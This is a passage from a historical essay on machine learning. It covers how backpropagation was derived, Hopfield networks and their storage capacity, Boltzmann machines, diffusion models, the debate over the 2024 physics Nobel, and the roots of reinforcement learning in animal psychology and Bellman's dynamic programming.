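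If a concept is a pattern over many units, that pattern has to be chosen or learned. In the group's model of word perception, Rumelhart and McClelland chose the internal representation themselves. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) acknowledged this in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, and presented backpropagation as a way for a network to learn its own representations.

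Rumelhart derived backpropagation in 1981 or 1982 (accounts differ), starting from Widrow and Hoff's rule for networks without hidden layers. In *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993), he says he pretended that all the units were linear, worked out how to train them, and then replaced them with smooth nonlinear units. McClelland gives Hinton more of the credit, though both accounts may be true. He recalls that Hinton suggested making error reduction an explicit goal, and that Rumelhart then found the procedure for reaching it.

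Hinton did not think much of the result. He told Rumelhart that hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical, a problem that small random starting weights prevent. He also expected training to get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves although much better ones exist. He worked instead on the Boltzmann machine, a rival method with roots in physics. Rumelhart hesitated too, and at a meeting in 1983 he spoke about a different learning method even though he had slides ready for backpropagation. Hinton returned to backpropagation only after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. He asked his students at Carnegie Mellon to help write the program, but none of them wanted to, so he wrote it himself in a weekend.

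### The experiments of 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1985 report became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, their group's two-volume book. A shorter version, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, appeared in *Nature* in October 1986 and contained two main demonstrations. Ronald Williams was a mathematician.

In the first, a network with six inputs, each on or off, was trained to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its centre. No single input indicates symmetry, so the task requires hidden units, and this network had two. After 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, each hidden unit had learned, without being given a method, equal and opposite weights for mirrored inputs. The inputs in a symmetrical pattern therefore cancelled out, both hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on. The three pairs of weights were in the ratio 1:2:4,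 so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gave a different total, and only its mirror image could balance it. With any other pattern, one of the hidden units fired and switched off the output.

The second experiment was closer to psychology. The researchers drew two family trees with the same shape, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the matching relatives, here Colin's two aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about age, nationality or family. The first hidden layer had only six units for the 24 people, which forced the network to describe each person more compactly.

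After the network had trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts, one of the six units mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as the corresponding Italian, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. It got the four remaining facts right, but four facts are a tiny test, and the families' identical trees made generalising easy. The experiment is much better evidence that hidden units can discover useful features than that networks would generalise well on real problems.

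The results also answered some of Hinton's old objections. Training very rarely got stuck in a bad local minimum, and when it did, the network usually had only just enough connections for the task. Hinton later told Galanos that critics had assumed for years, without checking, that local minima would be fatal. Minsky remained unconvinced, telling Olazaran that backpropagation was a trivial idea that needed about 100,000 repetitions and couldn't learn anything difficult. The symmetry network had needed 91,200 presentations to learn a six-input task, so his figure was about right.

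### Method, problem or audience

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | Aeronautical engineering | Grumman Aircraft | Up to 12 years at Grumman | Rocketry journal | Control theory |
| Linnainmaa | Computer science (doctorate, 1974) | Student, University of Helsinki | A master's project | Thesis in Finnish | Numerical analysis |
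| Werbos | Applied mathematics | Doctoral student, Harvard | At least six years | Thesis | Freud, by his account, and calculus |
| Rumelhart | Psychology | UC San Diego | Two or three years | Institute report, book and *Nature* | Widrow and Hoff's engineering rule |
| Hinton | Artificial intelligence | Carnegie Mellon | About 13 years on neural networks | The same | The same |

Rumelhart and colleagues cited only four works in *Nature*, including their own chapter. They credited Yann LeCun, then a student in France, and David Parker with discovering variants independently, but mentioned neither Werbos nor the control engineers. Rumelhart said later that they hadn't known of any precursors and perhaps should have looked harder. In 2020, Schmidhuber objected to a prize citation that credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it.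 According to Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?*, he wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton did claim to have clearly demonstrated that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this had made it popular.

Rumelhart, a psychologist, derived backpropagation without knowing of the earlier inventions, so psychology could be said to have supplied the method. But he used an engineering rule and the chain rule, and the suggestion to minimise error came from someone trained in AI. Werbos's account gives psychology a stronger claim in one respect, because he says the idea itself came from Freud, though few psychologists in the 1970s would have recognised the result as theirs. LeCun and Parker also had their own versions by 1985, so machine learning would probably have got the method within a few years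 without Rumelhart.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that psychology supplied a problem and an audience for a method engineers already had. The intermediate quantities are positions and speeds in Kelley's calculation and partial results of arithmetic in Linnainmaa's, and both men knew what these quantities meant before they began. A hidden unit has no meaning until training gives it one, and people who study how the mind represents words and family relationships have an obvious reason to ask what that meaning is. Ho's reaction to Werbos, if Werbos remembered it accurately, suggests that even an expert in the engineers' version could miss its value for neural networks.

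But psychologists weren't the only people interested in the problem. Widrow wanted to train hidden layers for engineering reasons, and Minsky and Papert had shown mathematically why networks needed them. The San Diego group added the question of what the hidden units would come to represent, along with experiments that answered it. Hinton and McClelland both say that these experiments made the difference. They are hardly neutral, but the comparison with Werbos supports them, since his 1982 paper had no such effect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the group published in *Nature*, which has far more readers than the conference volume in which Werbos published, and its book came out the same year as the *Nature* paper.

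The audience was also mainly psychologists at first. The book became a standard text in cognitive science, where researchers used its networks to model reading, memory and how children learn the past tense. Neural network researchers adopted backpropagation quickly, and by mid-1987 it was their most popular method for training hidden layers, but most other AI researchers did not take it up. Hinton recalled that the group had thought backpropagation "would solve everything" and was puzzled when it didn't.

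## What did physicists bring to neural networks in the 1980s?

The Boltzmann machine, which kept Hinton away from backpropagation for more than a year, extended a model by the physicist John Hopfield. Hopfield earned his doctorate at Cornell in 1958 and became known for his work on light in semiconductors. By 1968 he could no longer find problems in that field that suited him, and he turned to biological molecules. In *John J. Hopfield talking about his research experience from solid state physics*, Hopfield (2024) recalls that Princeton's physics department thought this work involved too many details. When Caltech offered him a chair in chemistry and biology, Princeton made no counter-offer, and he left in 1980.

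Francis Schmitt, a biologist who ran a small discussion group called the Neuroscience Research Program, wanted a physicist in it and invited John Hopfield to speak in about 1977. Hopfield knew no neuroscience, so he talked about how cells copy molecules accurately, and the audience understood little of it. He joined anyway. He thought the group would never explain how a mind arises from a brain, because doing so would need mathematics that none of its members handled easily. In the autumn of 1979 he began to work on networks of on-off neurons. When he told the group about them, one young listener said the talk was beautiful but had nothing to do with neurobiology.

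### A memory that runs downhill

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that could recall a whole item from part of it. His example was a reference to a physics paper, which the memory should complete from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from a misspelling of the name. Every unit in his network connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions, so there are no layers. Each unit is either on or off, which Hopfield wrote as 1 and 0, though the arithmetic is simpler with $+1$ and $-1$.

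To store a set of patterns, he raised the weight between two units for each pattern in which they had the same state, and lowered it for each pattern in which their states differed. If $\xi_i^\mu$ is the state of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$, then

$$w_{ij} = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\, \xi_j^\mu, \qquad w_{ii} = 0$$

This is Hebb's rule, applied once for each pattern. To recall a pattern, the user sets the units to a damaged version of it and lets them update one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies the states of the others by the weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

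Hopfield took from magnetism a way to show that this process must end. He gave every state of the network an energy,

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

In a magnet, $s_i$ is the direction atom $i$ points, and $w_{ij}$ is how strongly atoms $i$ and $j$ pull each other into alignment. When unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$, the energy changes by $-\Delta s_i \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$. A unit changes only in the direction of its total input, so $\Delta s_i$ and the sum have the same sign and the energy falls. There are finitely many states, so the network must eventually reach one where no single change can lower the energy. If the network stores only a few patterns, the states where it can settle include those patterns.

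Suppose four units store the pattern $(+1,-1,+1,-1)$. The weight is $+1$ between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and $-1$ between all other pairs. The network starts with unit 1 wrong and updates its units in the order 2, 1, 3, 4.

| Unit updated | Total input | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | | (−1, −1, +1, −1) | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | (−1, −1, +1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | −6 |
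| 3 | +3 | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | −6 |
| 4 | −3 | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | −6 |

Unit 1 flips to its correct value, and the other three stay as they are. If two units are wrong at the start, the energy is $+2$, and the network recovers the pattern only if a wrong unit updates first. If a correct unit updates first, the network settles into the pattern's mirror image, $(-1,+1,-1,+1)$, which always has the same energy as the original.

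Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units. With five patterns in 100 units, nearly every pattern was a resting state. With 15 patterns, about half changed in fewer than five units, and the rest turned into something quite different. He estimated that a network of $N$ units can hold about $0.15N$ patterns before recall fails badly. In a 30-unit network with five patterns, about 10% of random starting states led to spurious resting states with no obvious meaning.

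Physicists also look for behavior that doesn't depend on a system's details. Sound waves travel through any material, whatever the exact forces between its atoms, and Hopfield looked for similarly robust properties in networks. When he kept only the sign of each weight, the network still worked, though it held about a third fewer patterns. It also worked, with more errors, when connections ran in only one direction. This was his answer to the complaint that real neurons look nothing like his units. It is a reasonable answer for memory, but it cannot show that brains store memories in this way.

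### What others had already done

Most parts of Hopfield's model were older. In 1974 William Little, a physicist at Stanford, compared lasting patterns of activity in a neural network with the ordered states of a magnet. Little's units all updated at the same moment, and Hopfield, who cited him, saw only a limited resemblance between their models. For the storage rule, Hopfield cited Leon Cooper, a physicist who had helped explain superconductivity before turning to the theory of learning in the 1960s.

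The closest precursor to Hopfield's network came from outside physics. In 1972 Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematical engineer at the University of Tokyo, published an analysis of networks of threshold units that learn patterns as stable states. He worked out when many patterns can coexist and how well the network recalls them despite noise. Hopfield cited two of Amari's later papers but not this one. Around 1970, David Willshaw at Edinburgh built a memory with on-off connections. Hinton told Galanos that if Hopfield's network had come first, people could easily have seen Willshaw's as an advance on it.

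Hopfield added an energy function and the symmetric weights that make it possible. This turned a hard question about how neurons behave into one about where the energy is lowest, which physicists had tools to answer. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the physicists who followed him, explains the appeal in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024). Physicists usually know the forces and look for the lowest-energy states, whereas Hopfield chose the states and looked for forces that would produce them. Many physicists entered the field within a few years. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, says that Hopfield's papers came as a surprise despite the precursors, and attributes their influence partly to his connecting many communities. Bialek is Hopfield's colleague at Princeton and was celebrating his prize, but the influx of physicists is not in doubt.

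### How much can a network remember?

Hopfield's estimate of $0.15N$ came from simulations and a rough calculation. Physicists could improve on it because his network resembles a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others opposite ways. No arrangement satisfies every pair, so a spin glass has many low-energy arrangements instead of one. Giorgio Parisi had solved the standard model of such materials shortly before Hopfield's paper.

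In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, physicists in Israel, applied the same methods to a network that stores random patterns. They let $N$ grow without limit while the number of patterns stayed at a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of $N$, and calculated how closely the network's resting state matches a stored pattern, averaged over all random patterns. They used the replica method, which considers $n$ identical copies of a system and then lets $n$ shrink to zero. Mathematicians had not proved this step valid, but it had worked for spin glasses.

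Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found that recall in a Hopfield network fails abruptly when $\alpha$, the ratio of stored patterns to units, exceeds about 0.138. Just below this limit, the network recalls a pattern with fewer than 2% of its units wrong. The failure is sudden because errors cause more errors. When the network is in a stored pattern, each unit receives a signal of size 1 from that pattern, plus interference from the others that behaves like random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.138$ this is 0.37, enough to flip about 0.4% of the units. Those errors weaken the signal to the remaining units, so more of them flip. Below the limit this process soon stops, but above it the errors multiply until the pattern is lost. They also found that the stored patterns are the lowest-energy states only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138,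 the network can still recall them, but states that resemble no pattern have lower energy.

Their limit applies to Hopfield's recipe for the weights. Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist at Edinburgh, asked in 1988 what the best possible weights could do. She considered every set of weights, including those in which the two directions of a connection differ, and calculated what fraction of them would make all the patterns stable. This fraction shrinks as patterns are added, and the capacity is the point at which it reaches zero. If the input to each unit must exceed its threshold by a safety margin $\kappa$, with the weights scaled to a fixed total size, the capacity is

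$$\alpha_c(\kappa) = \left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t+\kappa)^2\, dt\right]^{-1}$$

With no margin, the integral is one half and the capacity is 2 patterns per unit, about 14 times Hopfield's. With $\kappa = 1$, the capacity falls to about 0.52. The margin matters because without one, a pattern is stable but the network may not recover it from a slightly damaged version. Thomas Cover, an electrical engineer, had already obtained the figure of 2 for perceptrons in 1965 by counting the ways a plane can divide a set of points. Gardner contributed a method that also worked with margins and that other physicists could extend to learning.

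That extension gave them a different kind of result from the theory that computer scientists and statisticians used. Learning theory mostly proved worst-case guarantees that, whatever the data, a model that fits enough examples will have an error below some bound. Physicists assumed that the data came from a particular random source and calculated the typical error. In 1990 Géza Györgyi, a Hungarian physicist, studied a perceptron with $N$ weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, that learns from examples labelled by another perceptron of the same kind. He found that after about $1.25N$ examples the error drops suddenly to zero, because only the correct weights still fit the data. With that many examples, the standard worst-case guarantee for the same perceptron allows an error of about 55%, which is worse than guessing.

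Average-case results can therefore show when learning will succeed, including sudden jumps that worst-case bounds do not show, but they depend on their assumptions. Györgyi's result requires random inputs and a rule that the network can represent exactly, and photographs and sentences meet neither condition. Worst-case bounds need no such assumptions, which is why they are often loose. Bialek describes how researchers later combined the two approaches, treating learning as a competition between how well a model fits the data and how many models fit about equally well.

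### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton developed the Boltzmann machine with Terrence Sejnowski, who had completed his doctorate under Hopfield in 1978. They wanted a network that would interpret its input instead of storing it. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) illustrates the idea with a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. Some units represent the lines, and hidden units represent the three-dimensional edges that could have produced them. A low-energy state of the network is a consistent interpretation of the drawing.

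They changed Hopfield's network in two ways. They added the hidden units, and they made every unit noisy. A unit with total input $z$ now turns on with probability $\sigma(z/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the same smooth curve that backpropagation uses and $T$ plays the part of temperature. A noisy network can climb out of a poor resting state. If it runs for long enough, it reaches thermal equilibrium, where the state keeps changing but the probability of finding it in any particular state $s$ settles to

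$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s'} e^{-E(s')/T}$$

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. David Ackley, a student at Carnegie Mellon, joined Hinton and Sejnowski for the full account, which appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1985. Their learning rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{free}}\right)$$

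where units are 1 or 0 and the angle brackets give the fraction of the time that units $i$ and $j$ are on together. For the first term, the trainer fixes the visible units to a training example and lets the hidden ones settle. For the second, all the units run freely, and Hinton compares this phase to dreaming. The rule lowers the energy of states that the data produce and raises the energy of states that the network produces by itself, until the two match.

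A Boltzmann machine can adjust each weight using information about only the two units it connects, although the right change depends on every other weight in the network. Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass to deliver information about the other weights. Hinton and Sejnowski were so convinced that the brain must learn the way a Boltzmann machine does that, Hinton says, they expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine.

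But the learning was very slow. $Z$ is a sum over every state of the network, and 100 units have about $10^{30}$ states, so nobody can calculate it. The trainer has to run the network to equilibrium and count, once for each example and again with the units free, before making one small change to the weights. The rule then subtracts one noisy estimate from another, so an accurate result takes many samples. Learning also slows as the weights grow, because larger weights produce higher barriers between low-energy states. At $T = 1$, a barrier of height 2 cuts the chance of crossing by a factor of about 7, and a barrier of height 10 cuts it by a factor of about 22,000. Hinton later said, in his interview with Galanos, that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well".

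### What survived

A simpler form of the Boltzmann machine survived. In 1986 Paul Smolensky, a member of the San Diego group with a doctorate in mathematical physics, described a version with no connections among the hidden units or among the visible ones. In this version, the hidden units reach equilibrium in a single step when an example is fixed on the visible units. The free phase was still slow, but around 2002 Hinton found a shortcut. The network reconstructs the example from the hidden units, updates the hidden units once more, and stops. Learning then uses the reconstruction in place of a sample from the free phase. This made restricted Boltzmann machines, as Smolensky's version came to be called, practical. Hinton later used stacks of them to set the starting weights of deep networks, though researchers soon found easier ways to do that.

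Diffusion models have lasted better. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had a doctorate in biophysics, published the first with three colleagues in 2015, while he was working at Stanford with Surya Ganguli, a former string theorist. They started from non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. Their method destroys an image gradually by adding random noise. At each step,

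$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta}\;\varepsilon$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\beta$ is a small number. If $\beta = 0.02$, then after 1,000 steps the original image has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its strength and the rest is noise. A neural network learns to undo one step at a time. This is feasible because, when each step is small enough, the reverse of adding a little Gaussian noise is itself approximately a Gaussian step, so the network only has to estimate where that step should be centred. To make a new image, the user starts with pure noise and applies the learned steps in reverse.

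This avoids the problem that made the Boltzmann machine impractical, since the model never has to move between low-energy states until it reaches equilibrium. It takes a fixed number of steps, and each can be trained separately. The first results were modest. Diffusion models overtook other image generators only after 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training so that the network predicts the noise. By then Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, computer scientists at Stanford, had reached a closely related method from statistics, so physics supplied the first route to diffusion models but probably not the only one.

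In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov replaced the squares in his model's energy function with higher powers, which make the closest stored pattern dominate. With a power of $n$, the number of patterns the network can hold grows with the number of neurons $N$ as $N^{n-1}$ instead of $N$. A related version, with an exponential in place of a power, retrieves memories by almost the same calculation that transformers use to draw on earlier words. Researchers pointed this out only in 2020, three years after the transformer appeared, so the similarity may help explain transformers but played no part in their invention.

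Physicists still study why learning works. Sara Solla, a physicist at Northwestern University, told Physics Today about Ganguli's work on the local minima that Hinton had once expected to defeat backpropagation. Most apparent minima with high error turn out to have at least one direction in which the error still falls, so training can escape them. Others who trained as physicists went on to measure scaling laws.

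### Was it physics?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amari | Mathematical engineering | University of Tokyo | About five years | Computing journal | Mathematics of threshold units |
| Hopfield | Physics | Chemistry and biology, Caltech, and Bell Labs | Just over two years | *PNAS*, under biophysics | Magnetism |
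| Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky | Physics | Physics departments in Israel | Under three years | Physics journals | Spin-glass theory |
| Gardner | Physics | Physics, Edinburgh | A few years at most | Physics journals | Spin-glass theory |
| Sejnowski | Physics | Biophysics, Johns Hopkins | At least five years | *Cognitive Science* | Statistical physics |
| Hinton | Artificial intelligence | Computer science, Carnegie Mellon | About 11 years on neural networks | The same | The same |
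| Sohl-Dickstein | Biophysics | Stanford | About six years on related models | Machine learning conference | Non-equilibrium thermodynamics |

In October 2024 Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Nobel Prize, *John J. Hopfield*). Wang and Zhang, two physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote that the award surprised many people. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, found it hard to see the work as a discovery in physics and suspected that hype about AI had influenced the committee.

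The disagreement is partly about whether a subject or a method defines physics. Artificial networks are human inventions, so a physics confined to the natural world would exclude them. Francesca Mignacco, a physicist at Princeton, argued in Physics Today that methods and mindsets separate the disciplines, and Hopfield took the same view in his Nobel lecture, *Physics is a point of view* (Hopfield, 2025). The philosopher Peter Ludlow also did not object to a computer scientist winning, noting in *About that Nobel Prize in Physics* (Ludlow, 2025) that computational models describe properties that must ultimately have a basis in the physical world. Even a definition limited to the natural world probably admits the work of the 1980s, because Hopfield, Hinton and Sejnowski all thought they were studying brains. The work of Gardner and the spin-glass theorists is even easier to classify as physics,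 since they used physicists' methods on what was mathematically a magnet and published in physics journals.

The citation's claim that this work enabled machine learning is harder to defend. Most of today's networks learn by backpropagation and have no energy function of Hopfield's kind. Physics Today counts a 1984 paper by Hopfield among those that introduced the smooth units backpropagation needs, but Rumelhart had already derived the method, with such units, by 1982. Bialek concedes that we might have had ChatGPT without Hopfield's network or the Boltzmann machine, but insists that both were part of the path that actually led to it. The best evidence for his view is the restricted Boltzmann machine's role in the revival of neural networks.

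Schmidhuber objected to the prize on grounds of priority, as he had over backpropagation, arguing that Amari had published the network ten years before Hopfield. He is largely right about the memory and the storage rule, but Amari's 1972 paper did not contain the energy function, which brought in the spin-glass theorists and gave Hinton and Sejnowski the starting point for the Boltzmann machine.

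## Where did reinforcement learning come from?

Backpropagation needs a correct answer for every example, and Hopfield's network needs the patterns it will store. In many problems, neither is available. A program that plays a board game may get no feedback until the game ends, and it must then work out which of its moves deserve credit for the result. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, is an attempt to solve it.

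In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) trace reinforcement learning to the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of control, with a smaller third line of work that includes a checkers program. They did the most to join these lines, so they are writing partly about themselves, but they give much credit to earlier researchers.

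### Cats, rabbits and a black square

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat had to press a platform, pull a string and push a bar to open one of the boxes. Cats clawed at everything until something worked, and over repeated attempts their escape times fell, in one example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike later stated the principle as the law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does.

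In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, by contrast, the food arrived whatever the dog did, so the dog could only learn to predict it. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, psychologists at Yale, published the best-known rule for this kind of learning in 1972. They wanted to explain an effect called blocking. An experimenter sounds a tone before each puff of air to a rabbit's eye, until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then presents a light together with the tone before each puff. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit hardly responds, even though a puff had followed it every time before.

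Rescorla and Wagner gave each stimulus a strength $V$, which measures how well it predicts the outcome. When stimuli $A$ and $X$ appear together, their strengths add up, and each one changes by

$$\Delta V_A = \alpha_A\,\beta\,(R - V_{AX}), \qquad \Delta V_X = \alpha_X\,\beta\,(R - V_{AX}), \qquad V_{AX} = V_A + V_X$$

Here $R$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the learning speeds for the stimulus and the outcome. The animal learns only when the outcome surprises it. If $R = 1$ and the tone already has a strength of 1, the bracket is zero and the light gains nothing. If the tone and the light had appeared together from the start, with equal learning speeds, each would have reached 0.5.

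The Rescorla-Wagner model is essentially Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, which Rumelhart started from. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, found that psychologists had used it to study verbal learning, social judgement and even colour after-effects. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to the model became a benchmark for neural networks.

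But the rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores the order of stimuli within it. Pavlov had described an experiment in which order matters. His assistant taught a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following it with food, then showed the dog a black square just before the metronome, with no food afterwards. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square, an effect psychologists call second-order conditioning.

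### Bellman's equation and Samuel's checkers

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, studied sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the later ones. In the 1950s he gave every state of a system a value, the total reward that someone who chooses well can expect from that state onwards. The values must satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

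where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that leads straight to a final reward of 10 is worth 10, the state before it is worth 9, and the one before that 8.1.

Bellman called solving this equation dynamic programming. In its simplest form, it starts from the last decision and works backwards, much as the engineers who planned flight paths did. The method requires knowing every probability in advance and doing a calculation for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables describing the system. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

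Arthur Samuel needed neither the probabilities nor a complete list of states. He needed a way to adjust the weights his checkers program used to score positions, without being given the value of any position. At each turn, the program looked a few moves ahead, assuming that both sides would play their best, and noted the score of the position it expected to reach. It then adjusted its weights to bring its score for the current position closer to that later score, which was usually more reliable because the later position was nearer the end of the game. Samuel published the method in 1959. He seems to have taken the initial idea from Claude Shannon, who had suggested in 1950 that a chess program might improve by modifying its own scoring function.

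Samuel's adjustment is a version of Bellman's backward step, but neither man seems to have known of the other's work. Barto (2019), in a memoir also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, reports finding no reference to either man in the other's publications, and thinks AI researchers and control engineers had too little contact. There was also a conceptual obstacle, because dynamic programming appeared to run backwards in time, while an animal or a program has to learn as time moves forwards.

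### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Few AI researchers studied learning from rewards in the 1960s and 1970s, although several thought they were doing so. Rosenblatt and Widrow wrote about rewards and punishments, but their machines learned by being given the correct answers. Widrow returned to the subject in 1973 with a rule that learned blackjack from wins and losses, but he did not continue this work.

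Harry Klopf, a physiologist and senior scientist at the US Air Force, argued in 1972 that learning research had lost sight of the drive to obtain something from the environment. He proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that treats excitatory input as reward and inhibitory input as punishment, and changes its connections to get more reward and less punishment.

The University of Massachusetts at Amherst ran a project to judge whether Klopf's idea was new and worth pursuing. The professors in charge had founded a centre there for neuroscience and AI. Barto joined them in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher. He had a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer and communication sciences from Michigan. Sutton, who had a bachelor's degree in psychology from Stanford, began working with Barto in 1978 and became his first doctoral student.

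Barto says he and Sutton were first surprised to find that machine learning researchers had largely abandoned trial and error without noticing. Error correction requires someone to know the right answer, whereas a reward only indicates how well the system did. They concluded that Klopf was right that trial and error had been neglected, though Samuel's program was closer than Klopf's neurons to the method they eventually developed. In 1978 Sutton took up Klopf's ideas and described learning rules driven by changes between successive predictions. He and Barto turned these rules into a model of Pavlovian conditioning, which they published in 1981.

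In 1983, Sutton and Barto, with Barto's student Charles Anderson, used the method to balance a pole on a moving cart. The system received no signal until the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. One part, the critic, learned to predict failure. The other, the actor, used changes in that prediction as immediate feedback on its last push, so it could learn before the pole fell.

### Temporal differences

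The rule at the centre of this work is

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the temporal-difference error. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, it is the gap between a prediction and what happened, but "what happened" now includes the next prediction. With $\gamma = 0$ the two rules are nearly the same. The first two terms in the bracket are also what Bellman's equation contains, except that the learner uses the one outcome it experienced instead of an average over all possible outcomes.

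Pavlov's experiment shows the difference. Suppose the dog already values the metronome at 1 and the square at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. No food arrives, so the reward is always 0. The first step runs from the square to the metronome, and the second from the metronome to nothing:

$$V(\text{square}) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0) = 0.45$$

$$V(\text{metronome}) = 1 + 0.5\,(0 + 0 - 1) = 0.5$$

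The square has gained value, as it did for Pavlov's dog. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats both stimuli as part of one trial without food and, with the same learning rate, changes the value of each by $0.5 \times (0 - 1)$. The square's value falls to −0.5, so the model predicts that the dog will treat it as a sign that no food is coming. In the temporal-difference model, the square's value stays at 0.45 on the second trial and then declines, because the metronome has been losing value too. Real animals also lose second-order conditioning if the food never returns, which makes the effect hard to demonstrate. With long training, though, they can learn to treat the square as a sign of no food, which is closer to the Rescorla–Wagner prediction, so neither model is complete.

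Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated the temporal-difference rule from the choice of actions and studied it as a way to predict. His example is a forecaster who estimates each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the usual method waits until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast arrives.

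Sutton showed that the two approaches are closely related. If it does rain, Monday's error is 50 points, which is the sum of the changes in the forecast from Monday to Saturday. A learner can therefore make part of the correction each day, as the forecast changes. One version gives every earlier prediction equal credit for each change. Its total correction over the week is exactly what Widrow and Hoff's rule would produce, but the learner doesn't have to store the whole week. Other versions give more credit to recent predictions, and Sutton argued that these learn faster. He credited Samuel with the earliest use of such a method and explained that nobody had understood why it worked, because researchers had studied it only inside larger systems.

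### Q-learning and backgammon

Bellman's theory came fully into the subject only in 1989, through Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis at Cambridge. Watkins gave values to actions as well as states. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, then after each action the learner makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

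A program that knows only the values of states has to know where each action leads before it can choose one. Q-learning gives each action in each state its own value, so the program can pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning keeps the maximum from Bellman's equation but does not need the probabilities of the outcomes, because the learner meets each outcome about as often as it occurs and many small updates average them. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) brought these ideas back to control theory at the American Control Conference, where they presented Q-learning to engineers as a simple way to control systems whose behaviour was not known in advance. Williams had worked on backpropagation with Rumelhart and Hinton.

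The most persuasive early result came from Gerald Tesauro at IBM, who had a physics doctorate from Princeton and had published a neural model of conditioning in 1986. His program TD-Gammon, which appeared in 1992, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from a backgammon position. It played against itself, and after each move it adjusted the network using the temporal-difference error and backpropagation.

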